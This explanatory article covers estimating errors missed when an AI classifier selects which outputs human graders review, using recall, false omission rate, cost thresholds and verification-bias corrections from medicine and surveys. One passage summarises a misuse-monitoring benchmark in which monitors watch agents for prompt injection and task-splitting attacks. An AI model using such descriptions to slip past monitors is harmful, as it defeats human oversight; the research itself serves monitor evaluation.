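# Estimating the errors human graders never see when AI triage selects what they review

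## How AI triage decides what human graders see

In AI triage, an AI classifier scores every item in a large set of AI outputs and picks the few that human graders will read. An output can be a chatbot's answer, the transcript of an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps), or a question in a benchmark (a standard test set that developers use to compare models). These sets can contain hundreds of millions of outputs, far too many for people to read in full.

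Graders review only the outputs the classifier selects, so their verdicts give the number of bad outputs in that group but not the number the classifier passed over. People working in medical screening, legal document review and survey statistics faced this problem before AI developers did, and much of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

### From scores to verdicts

In AI triage, a model scores every output, with higher scores for more suspicious ones. The operator sets a threshold, and outputs above it form the flagged set, which goes to human graders. The graders decide whether each output contains an error. An output contains an error if a careful reviewer with full information would judge it bad by the stated standard. Outputs below the threshold form the unflagged remainder, which nobody reviews by default. Depending on the setting, a company releases the unflagged answers to its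 users, a benchmark's maintainers leave the unflagged official answers as they are, or an investigator treats the unflagged transcripts as clean.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, describe the same sequence for a language model's answers: solve, score, select, intervene, release. The model answers a question, the answer gets a confidence score, and the deployer sends the least trusted answers to a person or has the model try them again. The other answers go straight to the user. The deployer fixes the number of answers it has the capacity to review, rather than a score threshold, and selects that many with the lowest scores. Both rules divide the answers at some score, but a fixed threshold lets the workload vary from batch to batch, while a fixed number of reviews lets the threshold vary. With a fixed number, only the order of the scores matters, so a score of 0.8 need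 not mean an 80% chance that the answer is correct.

Benchmark audits use a variety of scores. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong official answers in seven benchmarks by collecting the responses of 114 models. For each question, they fitted two curves to the responses, one in which stronger models are more likely to give the official answer, as is normal, and one in which they are less likely. The score is how much better the second curve fits than the first, so zero is the natural threshold. Of the 19,164 questions, 874 scored above zero.

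*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used a more direct score on MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical risk calculations. AI agents recomputed each of the 1,047 test answers from the patient's notes without seeing the official one, and a new answer counted only if at least four of five runs agreed on it. The score was the relative gap between the new answer and the official one, and a gap above 5% marked a likely error. The audit found that at least 27% of the official answers, more than 280, were likely wrong or impossible to compute. Physicians adjudicated 50 of these, drawn from a list that put the largest disagreements first. So when graders' time is expensive enough, they may not see even all the flagged cases.

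The same design appears elsewhere. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked 286 of the 731 tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro for closer review. The AI developer Anthropic narrowed about 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million in a search for unintended internet access, though its model Claude, rather than human graders, read those 9.2 million. Online platforms similarly use classifiers to route suspect posts to human moderators.

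### Four cells and five rates

Outputs fall into four cells, depending on whether they contain an error and whether the classifier flags them. In the running example, a developer has 1,000,000 outputs, of which 5,000 contain errors. The classifier flags 20,000 outputs, including 4,500 of those with errors.

| | Contains an error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 caught errors | 15,500 false alarms | 20,000 |
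| Unflagged | 500 missed errors | 979,500 correct passes | 980,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

The four cells are called true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Graders fill in the top row by reading 20,000 outputs, in which they find 4,500 errors and 15,500 false alarms. In practice, the developer would know only the bottom row's total, 980,000, and not how it splits into 500 missed errors and 979,500 correct outputs. The split is known here only because the example is invented.

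Everything above assumes that the graders' verdicts are correct. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) makes the same assumption so that reviewer mistakes do not obscure the effects of the threshold, the spread of scores and the review budget. Real graders make mistakes, which complicates the top row as well as the bottom one.

Five rates summarise the table. *Prevalence* is the share of all outputs that contain an error, here 5,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.5%. The *review rate* is the share of all outputs that go to graders, here 2%, and it measures the workload. The developer knows the review rate exactly because it counts its own reviews, but it does not know the prevalence, which also depends on the missed errors.

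*Recall*, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of all errors that the classifier flags. In the example it is 4,500 out of 5,000, or 90%. Calculating recall requires a list of all the errors, or at least a representative sample of them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested whether AI auditors would find 24 problems that human experts had already corrected in a bioinformatics benchmark. The best single model pinpointed 13, a recall of 54.2%. That figure is relative to the experts' list, so a problem that the experts also missed would not count against any model.

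*Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that contain an error, here 4,500 out of 20,000, or 22.5%. Graders measure it by reviewing the flagged outputs, which helps explain why audits often report it. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used OpenAI's model o1 to check the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision. But high precision is compatible with any level of recall. For example, a classifier that flags one error and misses a thousand others has 100% precision.

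The *false omission rate* is the share of unflagged outputs that contain an error. In the example, it is 500 out of 980,000, or 0.051%, about one output in 2,000. Legal document reviewers call it elusion, and Gulati and Wunder call it residual risk because it is the error rate among answers that reach users unreviewed.

Accuracy, the share of outputs the classifier puts on the right side of the threshold, is close to useless here. The classifier in the example gets 984,000 outputs right, or 98.4%, but one that never flagged anything would get 99.5% right.

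### How recall and the false omission rate determine each other

Recall and the false omission rate both reflect the errors that triage misses. Recall is the share of all errors that triage flags, so the share it misses is one minus recall. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged outputs that contain errors.

Take N outputs. The number of errors is prevalence × N. The classifier misses the fraction (1 − recall) of them, so the number of missed errors is prevalence × (1 − recall) × N. The unflagged remainder holds (1 − review rate) × N outputs. Dividing the first count by the second, N cancels:

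false omission rate = prevalence × (1 − recall) / (1 − review rate)

For the running example this gives 0.005 × 0.10 / 0.98, or 0.051%, which matches the table. Gulati and Wunder prove the identity in this form for any finite set of outputs that contains at least one error. It holds regardless of how the classifier works or how its scores are distributed. It fails only when graders review everything, because the unreviewed set is then empty and has no error rate.

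Recall and the false omission rate therefore carry the same information once prevalence and the review rate are fixed, so an auditor who reports both has reported one finding twice. But the two numbers can give very different impressions. Suppose a worse classifier flags the same 2% of the million outputs but catches only half of the errors. It misses 2,500 errors instead of 500, and its false omission rate is 0.005 × 0.50 / 0.98, or about 0.26%. An operator could truthfully report that more than 99.7% of the unreviewed outputs are correct, even though they contain half of all the errors.

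When errors are rare, the false omission rate has a narrow range of possible values. If the developer picked 20,000 outputs at random, the expected recall would be 2% and the false omission rate would equal the prevalence, 0.5%. Perfect triage would reduce the false omission rate to zero. Because perfect and random selection differ by only half a percentage point, a false omission rate means little without the prevalence.

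The audit by Land and Bikel shows the effect in real data, because they had verdicts on both sides of the threshold. Of the 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong official answer or no single defensible one, compared with 3% of the 18,290 unflagged questions. That is about 708 flagged questions and 549 unflagged ones, so the implied recall is roughly 56%, or between 53% and 61% allowing for the rounding in "3%".

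Even that figure may be too high. The verdicts came from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that weighed the arguments of several strong models, and Land and Bikel acknowledge that such verdicts are not independent of the disagreement their score measures. If strong models all accept a wrong official answer, both the score and the verdicts would probably miss the error. The calculation also leaves out 1,822 questions that Land and Bikel removed before scoring, mostly because every generative model had given the same answer.

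Gulati and Wunder could fill in all four cells without human graders because their test problems come with answer keys. Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, solved problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set, and then judged their own answers. The study compared two scores. The first was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The second came from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations during that judgment. With 5% of answers under review, the probe caught more errors than the "yes" probability in all six combinations of model and test set, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The prevalence and recall below are the paper's figures for the probe, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

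| Model and test set | Prevalence | Recall at 5% review | Precision | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, GSM8K | 6.1% | 48.7% | 59% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 8.1% | 40.2% | 65% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 17.8% | 22.7% | 81% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 3, MATH | 18.4% | 25.4% | 93% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, MATH | 27.0% | 17.0% | 92% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 49.4% | 10.1% | nearly 100% | 46.7% |

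Precision is highest when recall is lowest. Llama got about half of the MATH problems wrong, so reviewing one answer in twenty could catch at most about a tenth of its errors. The probe came very close to that limit. Nearly every answer it flagged was wrong, but so were 46.7% of the answers it let through. Graders who saw only the flagged answers would have seen almost no false alarms.

The table also shows why false omission rates should not be compared between different bodies of output. Gemma's rate on GSM8K is far below Llama's on MATH, mostly because Gemma's answers were wrong less often. Changes in the rate also depend on the prevalence of errors. On GSM8K, switching from the "yes" score to the probe raised recall by 22.5 points for Gemma and by only 10.7 for Llama, yet the false omission rate fell by 1.44 points for Gemma and by 2.01 for Llama. This happened because a gain in recall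 lowers the false omission rate in proportion to prevalence / (1 − review rate), and Llama's prevalence was almost three times Gemma's. Gulati and Wunder therefore advise comparing such reductions only between scores on the same population.

To get recall out of the identity one needs the prevalence, which a developer in the field does not have. The caught errors offer a way round. They make up review rate × precision of all outputs, and the missed errors make up (1 − review rate) × false omission rate. Recall is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

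recall = (review rate × precision) / (review rate × precision + (1 − review rate) × false omission rate)

The developer knows the review rate and the graders measure the precision, so only the false omission rate is unknown. Recall is very sensitive to it. With 4,500 errors caught, a false omission rate of 0.051% means a recall of 90%. At 0.1%, the remainder would hold 980 missed errors and recall would be 82%. At 0.5%, it would hold 4,900 missed errors, more than the classifier caught.

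## Trading recall against reviewer workload

A developer that wants to miss fewer errors can lower the threshold and have graders read more outputs. The price per error rises on the way down, because a useful classifier puts most errors near the top of its ranking and the outputs further down are almost all correct. In the running example, the top 20,000 outputs hold 4,500 of the 5,000 errors. Suppose the other 500 lie further down like this:

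| Rank by score | Outputs | Errors | Reviews per error | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20,000 | 20,000 | 4,500 | about 4 | 90% |
| 20,001 to 40,000 | 20,000 | 300 | 67 | 96% |
| 40,001 to 200,000 | 160,000 | 150 | about 1,070 | 99% |
| 200,001 to 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 50 | 16,000 | 100% |

Doubling the workload to 40,000 reviews raises recall by six percentage points. Gaining the next three points requires another 160,000 reviews, and gaining the last point requires 800,000 more.

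### When a review is worth its cost

How far down to go depends on what a review costs and what a missed error costs. Let p be the probability that a particular output contains an error. If nobody reviews the output, the expected loss is p × the cost of a miss. If a grader reviews it, the developer pays for the review whether or not there is an error. Assume for now that the grader always recognises an error and that the developer can then prevent all of its harm. Reviewing is cheaper than not reviewing when

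p > cost of a review / cost of a miss

Suppose a review costs $5 and a missed error costs $1,000, so a band is worth reviewing if more than 0.5% of its items are errors. Errors make up 22.5% of the first band, 1.5% of the second, 0.09% of the third and 0.006% of the fourth, so the developer should review only the first two. The second band costs $100,000 to review and prevents $300,000 of harm, while the third would cost $800,000 and prevent only $150,000. If a missed error cost $10,000, the third band would also be worth reviewing. The fourth would be worth reviewing only if a missed error cost more than $80,000.

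Average cost is a poor guide here. Reviewing the top 200,000 outputs would cost $1 million and catch 4,950 errors, or about $200 per error, well below the $1,000 cost of a miss. But the last 150 of those errors would cost over $5,300 each to catch.

The rule also requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 2% of outputs scored 0.02 contain errors. If the classifier overstated the probabilities in the third band tenfold, at 0.9% instead of 0.09%, the developer would send graders 160,000 outputs that were not worth reading. Someone has to grade outputs with low scores to find out whether those scores are wrong.

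### When grader capacity sets the threshold

The developer may not have an agreed figure for how much weight to give a missed error, only a team that can read 20,000 outputs. That capacity fixes the review rate at 2%, so the developer sets the threshold at the 20,000th-highest score and accepts the resulting recall. The scores then don't need to be accurate probabilities, because they are used only to rank the outputs.

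A capacity limit still implies a maximum cost for a missed error. By stopping at 20,000 reviews, the developer skips a band in which about 67 reviews would catch one error. At $5 per review, that makes sense only if a miss costs less than about $333. A developer that puts the cost at $1,000 has too few graders.

Reviewer capacity also limits recall, as it did for Llama on MATH, because recall can be no higher than the review rate divided by the prevalence of errors. With a 2% review rate and 0.5% prevalence, the team has enough capacity to review every error. If a faulty model update raised prevalence to 4%, the same team could catch at most half of the errors, even with a perfect classifier.

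Developers often compare classifiers by a number that ignores capacity. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct output, with ties counting as half. Gulati and Wunder prove that it is closely related to the average recall over every possible review rate from 0% to 100%:

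average recall = prevalence / 2 + (1 − prevalence) × AUROC

Review rates above 20% therefore get four-fifths of the weight, even if the developer could never review that many outputs. If errors are spread evenly within each band of the running example, its classifier has an AUROC of 0.982. A worse classifier might place only 2,500 errors in the top 20,000 outputs and 2,300 in the next 20,000, with the lower bands unchanged. Recall at the developer's capacity would then fall from 90% to 50%, but AUROC would fall only to 0.974.

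Gulati and Wunder found the same problem when they compared the model's "yes" probability with the activation probe. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.873 for the "yes" probability and 0.858 for the probe, a difference that could be due to chance. But at 5% review, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Its advantage also depended on the review rate, so a result at one rate is weak evidence about another. At 10% review, the advantage was clear in only four of the six combinations of model and test set, and at 20% it had disappeared for Gemma and Qwen on GSM8K.

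### Scores too coarse for the budget

A threshold can only separate outputs with different scores. Suppose a language model rates each of the million outputs from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to 60,000 of them, including 4,800 of the 5,000 errors. Graders have time for 20,000. A threshold of 10 sends them three times as many outputs as they can review, and any stricter threshold sends none. If the developer picks 20,000 of the tied outputs at random, graders will catch about 1,600 errors. Recall is then 32%, even though 96% of the errors scored a 10, because the scores don't rank the tied outputs.

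In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors, which are AI systems that watch an agent for harmful behaviour, on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. Most monitors rated messages from 1 to 10, and for models run locally the score was the mean of five ratings. The budget allowed a monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. If more than 10% of the harmless transcripts get the highest score, no threshold that flags anything can meet the budget. They call this limit the saturation floor.

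Two monitors running on Google's model Gemma 4 had this problem with prompt injection, an attack that hides a malicious instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. Even at their strictest thresholds, they flagged 63% and 86% of the harmless transcripts. These transcripts also contained the malicious instruction, but the agent had declined to follow it. Both monitors judged whether the conversation contained a harmful request, which probably explains the high scores. A version that judged the agent's actions instead caught 99.7% of the harmful transcripts within the budget. A finer scale would not have helped the original monitors, because they could barely tell the two kinds of transcript apart.

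In the other attack, a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. Most monitors caught 78% to 96% of these harmful transcripts within the budget. But a 10% budget allows many false alarms when errors are rare. In the running example it would allow 99,500, about five times what the graders can read.

A yes-or-no verdict is the coarsest score because it fixes the review rate. For language models used as judges, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) therefore recommends asking for a graded score and applying the threshold outside the model, which turns a single point into a curve. It also warns that two judges at their default settings are arbitrary points on different curves, so one may look more sensitive merely because it flags more. Where the model's token probabilities are available, the probability of "yes" ranks items more finely than the answer itself, and Gulati and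 Wunder used it as their baseline for that reason.

### The price of recall in mammography

Breast screening offers unusually good data on this trade-off, because radiologists read every exam and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers they missed. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, took 114,229 screening exams from one institution, of which 864 had a cancer diagnosis within 12 months. They scored every exam with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of breast cancer, and simulated a policy in which radiologists skip exams below a threshold. Nobody actually skipped an exam. Grouping the published counts by score gives a real version of the table above:

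| Mirai score | Exams | Cancers | Exams per cancer | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.40 | 11,653 | 472 | 25 | 55% |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 17,356 | 169 | 103 | 74% |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 44,093 | 174 | 253 | 94% |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 29,840 | 46 | 649 | 99.7% |
| 0.02 and below | 11,287 | 3 | 3,762 | 100% |

Bernstein and colleagues examined two thresholds. At 0.20, radiologists would read 75% fewer exams, and the exams they skipped would include 223 cancers. At 0.05, the caseload would fall by 36% and the skipped exams would include 49 cancers. Radiologists had recalled 9,176 patients without cancer for further tests, and the 0.20 threshold would have avoided 5,803 of these false alarms.

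The study calls the 0.20 threshold mathematically optimal. It maximises Youden's J, which is recall plus the share of cancer-free exams that the AI rules out, minus one. Youden's J gives a percentage point of each equal weight, although one point of recall is about 9 cancers and one point of cancer-free exams ruled out is about 1,130 exams. The threshold is therefore optimal only if one missed cancer is as bad as about 131 unnecessary reads. A clinic that considered a missed cancer as bad as 400 unnecessary reads would choose a threshold of about 0.05 from the same data.

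Radiologists miss some cancers anyway, so triage would add to the missed total only those they would have caught. Of the 223 cancers below 0.20, radiologists had recalled 141 and missed 82, so triage would add 141 missed cancers. Below 0.05, it would add 30 of the 49.

Bernstein and colleagues then consider whether radiologists who read fewer exams, with a higher share of cancers among them, might do better on those exams. Above 0.05, the radiologists had missed 129 cancers. If they now found 30% of those, the gain of about 39 would more than offset the 30 lost, which gives the study's estimate of no additional missed cancers with 36% less work. The workload reduction is counted from the data, but the estimate of no additional missed cancers depends on the 30%, an assumption that Bernstein and colleagues call illustrative. At 10%, triage would lose 17 cancers on balance, and the break-even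 point is about 23%.

A smaller study tested a much lower review rate. Diana Miglioretti of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues ran two commercial algorithms on 3,468 exams, according to *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The highest-scoring 2% of exams, about 69, contained half of the screen-detected cancers.

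"Screen-detected" cancers are those that radiologists found at the screening exam. There were 20, so 50% recall means about 10 were caught. The 50% figure leaves out another five patients who were diagnosed with cancer within a year of a negative screen. Counting them, recall would be 40% if none of the five were in the top 2% and 60% if all were. The published AUROCs suggest that the omission matters for at least one of the algorithms. Its AUROC was 0.952 for screen-detected cancers but 0.852 for all 25, which implies that it ranked the other five no better than chance. The second algorithm scored 0.908 and 0.907, so it ranked the two groups about equally well. Five cancers are too few to establish whether the omission matters, and even 10 out of 20 is compatible with a true recall of roughly 30% to 70%.

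If the errors people miss are also hard for the AI, its recall will generally look better against errors people have already found than against all errors. In this study, radiologists would still have read the unflagged half of the cancers, because Miglioretti and colleagues proposed using the scores to choose patients for same-day follow-up, not to choose which exams to read. A low score would therefore delay a patient's diagnosis rather than prevent it.

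### Cheap recall in contract review

Reviewer workload does not always climb so fast as recall rises. In *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval*, Atri (2026) trained a small language model to pick out relevant clauses in contracts, where only about 0.6% of the candidates were relevant. With ordinary training, recall was 20% and precision was 25.6%. Weighting relevant clauses 200 times as heavily in training raised recall to 97.5% and lowered precision to 17.4%.

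These figures imply about four reviews per relevant clause found by the first version, and about six for each additional relevant clause found by the second. Reviewers would have to read about 3.4% of the clauses instead of 0.5%, a small amount of extra work for nearly five times the recall. The two versions had almost the same AUROC, 0.980 and 0.985, so the first probably ranked clauses well but flagged too few of them.

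Atri also tested a version of triage in which the classifier decides the clear cases alone and sends the doubtful ones to people. The thresholds had to keep the error rate among the automatic decisions to 2% or less on a validation set. At this prevalence, that limit doesn't protect recall, because calling every clause irrelevant would satisfy it. For the second version, the automatic decisions had no errors on the validation set but exceeded the limit on the test set, with an error rate of about 3%.

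### Reviewing where a verdict changes the outcome

The cost rule assumed that catching an error prevents all of its harm. Sometimes a grader can see that an answer is wrong but has no way to correct it. If a review can remove only a fraction a of the harm, the rule becomes

p > cost of a review / (a × cost of a miss)

If a review costs $5 and a missed error costs $1,000, an answer is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong is above 0.5%, assuming reviewers fix every error they see. If they fix only 10% of them (a = 0.1), that cutoff rises to 5%. An answer that might be wrong but is easy to fix may therefore deserve review more than one that is probably wrong but that nobody can fix.

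*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks answers for review by multiplying the estimated risk that an answer is wrong by how correctable and how serious the error would be, then dividing by the cost of the review. This raises the priority of a wrong number that a reviewer can look up in the cited table and lowers that of a claim that overstates the scope of its evidence, because the evidence may support more than one correct wording.

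Park and colleagues tested the ranking on 720 answers based on public data sets of financial questions and scientific claims. They had made half of the answers wrong by planting errors of five types. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, or 144, ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%. Neither could have gone below 60%, since 144 reviews cannot cover more than 40% of 360 wrong answers. However, ranking by risk selected about 43 errors that the benchmark's rules counted as repairable, while ranking by review value selected about 102. As a result, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained wrong after repairs with the risk ranking, compared with 71.6% with the review-value ranking.

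The breakdown by error type shows where the gain came from:

| Planted error | Correctability weight | Seriousness weight | Repairable under the rules | Left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 60 of 60 | 7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 60 of 60 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 32 of 60 | 78% |
| Mismatched conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0 of 120 | 63% |
| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0 of 60 | 100% |

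Park and colleagues set the weights by hand, and the error types with high weights are the same ones that the rules count as repairable. They acknowledge this connection but point out that the rules do not reuse the numerical weights. Even so, a ranking that favours repairable errors was bound to do well on a measure of repaired errors, provided it could recognise the error types. The advantage also depended on the weights. It vanished when Park and colleagues raised both components of the correctability weight by 0.2, which narrows the differences between types. This left 88.8% of wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 88.1% when ranking by risk alone.

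Another drawback was that the share of errors left unreviewed, weighted by seriousness, rose from 54.9% to 66.8%, because the mismatched conclusions and distorted scopes that Park and colleagues considered more harmful were also those they considered harder to fix. No human reviewers took part. The measure also does not count the benefit of withholding a wrong answer that nobody can repair, although in many settings that would prevent the harm just as well. For example, a benchmark's maintainers can delete a question without knowing its right answer, so correctability hardly matters in that case.

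The experiment shows that the two rankings can catch the same number of errors but very different ones. It does not establish how much a real team would gain. Park and colleagues also varied the share of wrong answers, and the advantage persisted down to 5%, which is still ten times the prevalence in the running example.

Gulati and Wunder provide some evidence from errors that models made on their own, though they tested extra computation rather than human review. They had Llama 3.1 solve each of 1,308 GSM8K problems five more times and took the majority answer, which corrected 120 wrong answers and spoiled 28 right ones. A selector given the results in advance would have retried only 9.2% of the problems and reached 91.7% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for retrying everything. The probe, which estimates only whether the current answer is wrong, achieved 26% of the possible improvement over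 random selection when it chose 10% of the problems. For Gemma 3, where five attempts corrected only 19 answers, it achieved 66%. Estimating which answers were wrong helped, but for Llama most of the possible gain depended on identifying which ones another attempt would fix.

A developer that ranks by review value also changes what its graders see. In Park and colleagues' benchmark, all 60 distorted scopes fell below the cutoff, so a grader who reviewed the entire queue would not have seen any of them.

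## What reviewing only the flagged outputs can reveal

A developer whose graders read only flagged outputs can measure precision but not recall. In the running example precision is 22.5%, and a random 1,000 of the 20,000 flagged outputs would have been enough to estimate it to within about 2.6 percentage points. Recall also depends on the errors among the 980,000 outputs that nobody read. Every row below fits the graders' verdicts equally well:

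| Missed errors | Prevalence | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45% | 22.5% | 100% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 22.5% | 90% |
| 4,500 | 0.9% | 22.5% | 50% |
| 95,500 | 10% | 22.5% | 4.5% |
| 980,000 | 98.45% | 22.5% | 0.46% |

Grading flagged outputs for another year would make the estimate of precision more exact but would not narrow the range for recall.

### Bounds and the assumptions that narrow them

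*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines a quantity as partially identified if the observed data are compatible with more than one value of it. The economist Charles Manski developed a body of methods from this idea. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), he showed in 1989 that selectively observed data can limit an average to a range but cannot determine its exact value without further assumptions.

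Prevalence is the denominator in the earlier formula for recall. It is the sum of the caught errors, which make up 0.45% of all outputs, and the missed errors, which make up 0.98 × the false omission rate. That rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so prevalence lies between 0.45% and 98.45%. The range is 98 points wide because nobody reviewed 98% of the outputs. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the same result for missing data in general. If 10% of people fail to answer a survey, the range is only 10 points wide. Even so, the statistician William Cochran considered such bounds for surveys in 1953 and abandoned them because they were often too conservative.

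Assumptions can narrow the range. Suppose the developer sorts the flagged outputs by score into four blocks of 5,000 and finds error rates of 60%, 20%, 7% and 3%, which add up to the 4,500 caught errors. Each assumption below then sets a limit on the missed errors:

| Assumption | Most missed errors | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 980,000 | 0.46% |
| Unflagged outputs are bad no more often than flagged ones | 220,500 | 2% |
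| Unflagged outputs are bad no more often than the last flagged block | 29,400 | 13% |
| At most 1% of all outputs contain an error | 5,500 | 45% |

The highest possible recall is 100% in every row. Few people would dispute the assumption that limits missed errors to 220,500, since it only requires the classifier to do at least as well as a random draw. But the resulting minimum recall of 2% is of little use. The limit based on the last block is stronger, but it could fail if the classifier gives low scores to a whole type of error. The 1% ceiling on prevalence has to come from outside the flagged set, perhaps from a full review of an earlier release, and may no longer hold. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*.

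Some assumptions produce a single estimate. The usual one is that data are missing at random, which in its simplest form means that unreviewed items resemble reviewed ones. Here it would give a false omission rate of 22.5% and recall of 2%, but it treats the classifier's scores as uninformative. A developer could instead extend the trend in the four blocks below the threshold. If the error rate kept falling by 60% per block, about 100 missed errors would remain and recall would be 98%. If it levelled off at 0.5%, 4,900 would remain and recall would be 48%. The verdicts on flagged outputs are consistent with both extrapolations.

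### Verification bias in diagnostic testing

Medical researchers encountered this problem in studies of screening tests. Doctors usually perform a biopsy, which settles whether a patient has cancer, only if the result of a cheaper test is abnormal. If researchers calculate the cheaper test's sensitivity from the biopsied patients alone, they leave out most of the cancers it missed. This error is called verification bias.

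Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied 75% of patients with abnormal scans and only 10% of those with normal scans, so missed cancers are heavily underrepresented.

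A correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 scales each group back up to its full size. In the terms of AI triage, let F be the number of flagged outputs and f the error rate among those that graders reviewed. Let U and u be the same quantities for unflagged outputs. Then

corrected recall = (F × f) / (F × f + U × u)

For the hospital, F × f is 100 × 50/75, or about 67 cancers, and U × u is 400 × 5/40, or 50 cancers. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 67 out of 117, or 57%. This is the earlier formula for recall written in counts, with the false omission rate estimated from the reviewed negatives.

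The correction assumes that whether a patient gets a biopsy depends only on recorded information, here the scan result. Suppose doctors chose 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans for biopsy because they looked ill in ways nobody recorded. The 12.5% cancer rate among those 40 would then be too high to apply to the other 360. If only nine of the 360 had cancer, the true sensitivity would be about 83%, not 57%. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it reviewed unflagged outputs only after users complained, then applied the error rate in those outputs to all the other unflagged ones.

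If graders review no unflagged outputs, the correction is undefined. The rate u is the number of errors found in unflagged outputs divided by the number of unflagged outputs reviewed, which here is 0/0. Treating u as zero would give any classifier a recall of 100%, however many errors it missed.

The prostate cancer study IP1-PROSTAGRAM came very close to this situation. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed 403 men who had each taken three screening tests. The study advised a biopsy if any test was positive. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because a computer system had detected a lesion. The Begg–Greenes correction applies his result to the other 220, so it would count all of them as having cancer if he had it and none if he did not. The corrected sensitivities stayed close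 to the uncorrected ones, which suggests that his biopsy was clear. Day and colleagues note the standard advice to verify a random share of the negatives.

A handful of verified negatives is not much better. In the hospital example, finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 77%. Finding one would raise it to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a cervical cancer study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no false negatives. One false negative would have lowered that figure to 70%.

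AI screening for tuberculosis leaves out even these few. *The Unverified Negatives*, by dgdalisay, describes programmes in which software reads chest X-rays and people with suspicious images get a laboratory test. In the Philippines, 40,486 people with low scores and no symptoms received no confirmatory test, so nobody can calculate how many of them had the disease. The essay attributes this gap to the design of the programmes rather than a lack of resources, but also reports that test cartridges are scarce. Scarcity explains why the programmes don't test everyone with a low score, but it is a weaker reason for testing none of them, since testing 1% of the Philippine group would have taken only about 405 cartridges.

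### Weighting verdicts by the chance of review

Inverse-probability weighting reaches the same kind of correction through individual outputs. If an output had a one-in-ten chance of review, it represents itself and, on average, nine similar outputs that graders did not read. An error found in it therefore counts as ten errors:

estimated number of errors = sum of 1 / (chance of review) over all errors found

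In the hospital example, patients with abnormal scans had a 75% chance of a biopsy, so each cancer found among them counts as 1.33. Patients with normal scans had a 10% chance, so each cancer found among them counts as 10. The total is again 117, and sensitivity is again 57%. Weighting is more useful when the chance of review varies from item to item, because it does not require grouping the items.

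Suppose the developer in the running example reviews every flagged output and gives each unflagged one a 1% chance of review. Graders would read about 9,800 more outputs and find about five more errors. Each of these errors would have a weight of 100, so together they would represent 500 missed errors, and the estimated recall would be 90%.

The method works only if every output that might contain an error has some chance of review, a condition statisticians call overlap or positivity. A fixed threshold violates this condition because unflagged outputs have zero chance of review, so their weight would be 1/0. The problem is easy to miss because a program that sums over only the reviewed outputs never divides by zero. It reports 4,500 errors in total and a recall of 100%.

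Very small chances of review satisfy the condition but give unstable estimates. With a chance of one in 10,000, graders would read about 98 unflagged outputs and probably find no errors, so the estimated recall would be 100%. If they found one error, it would count as 10,000 errors and the estimate would drop to 31%.

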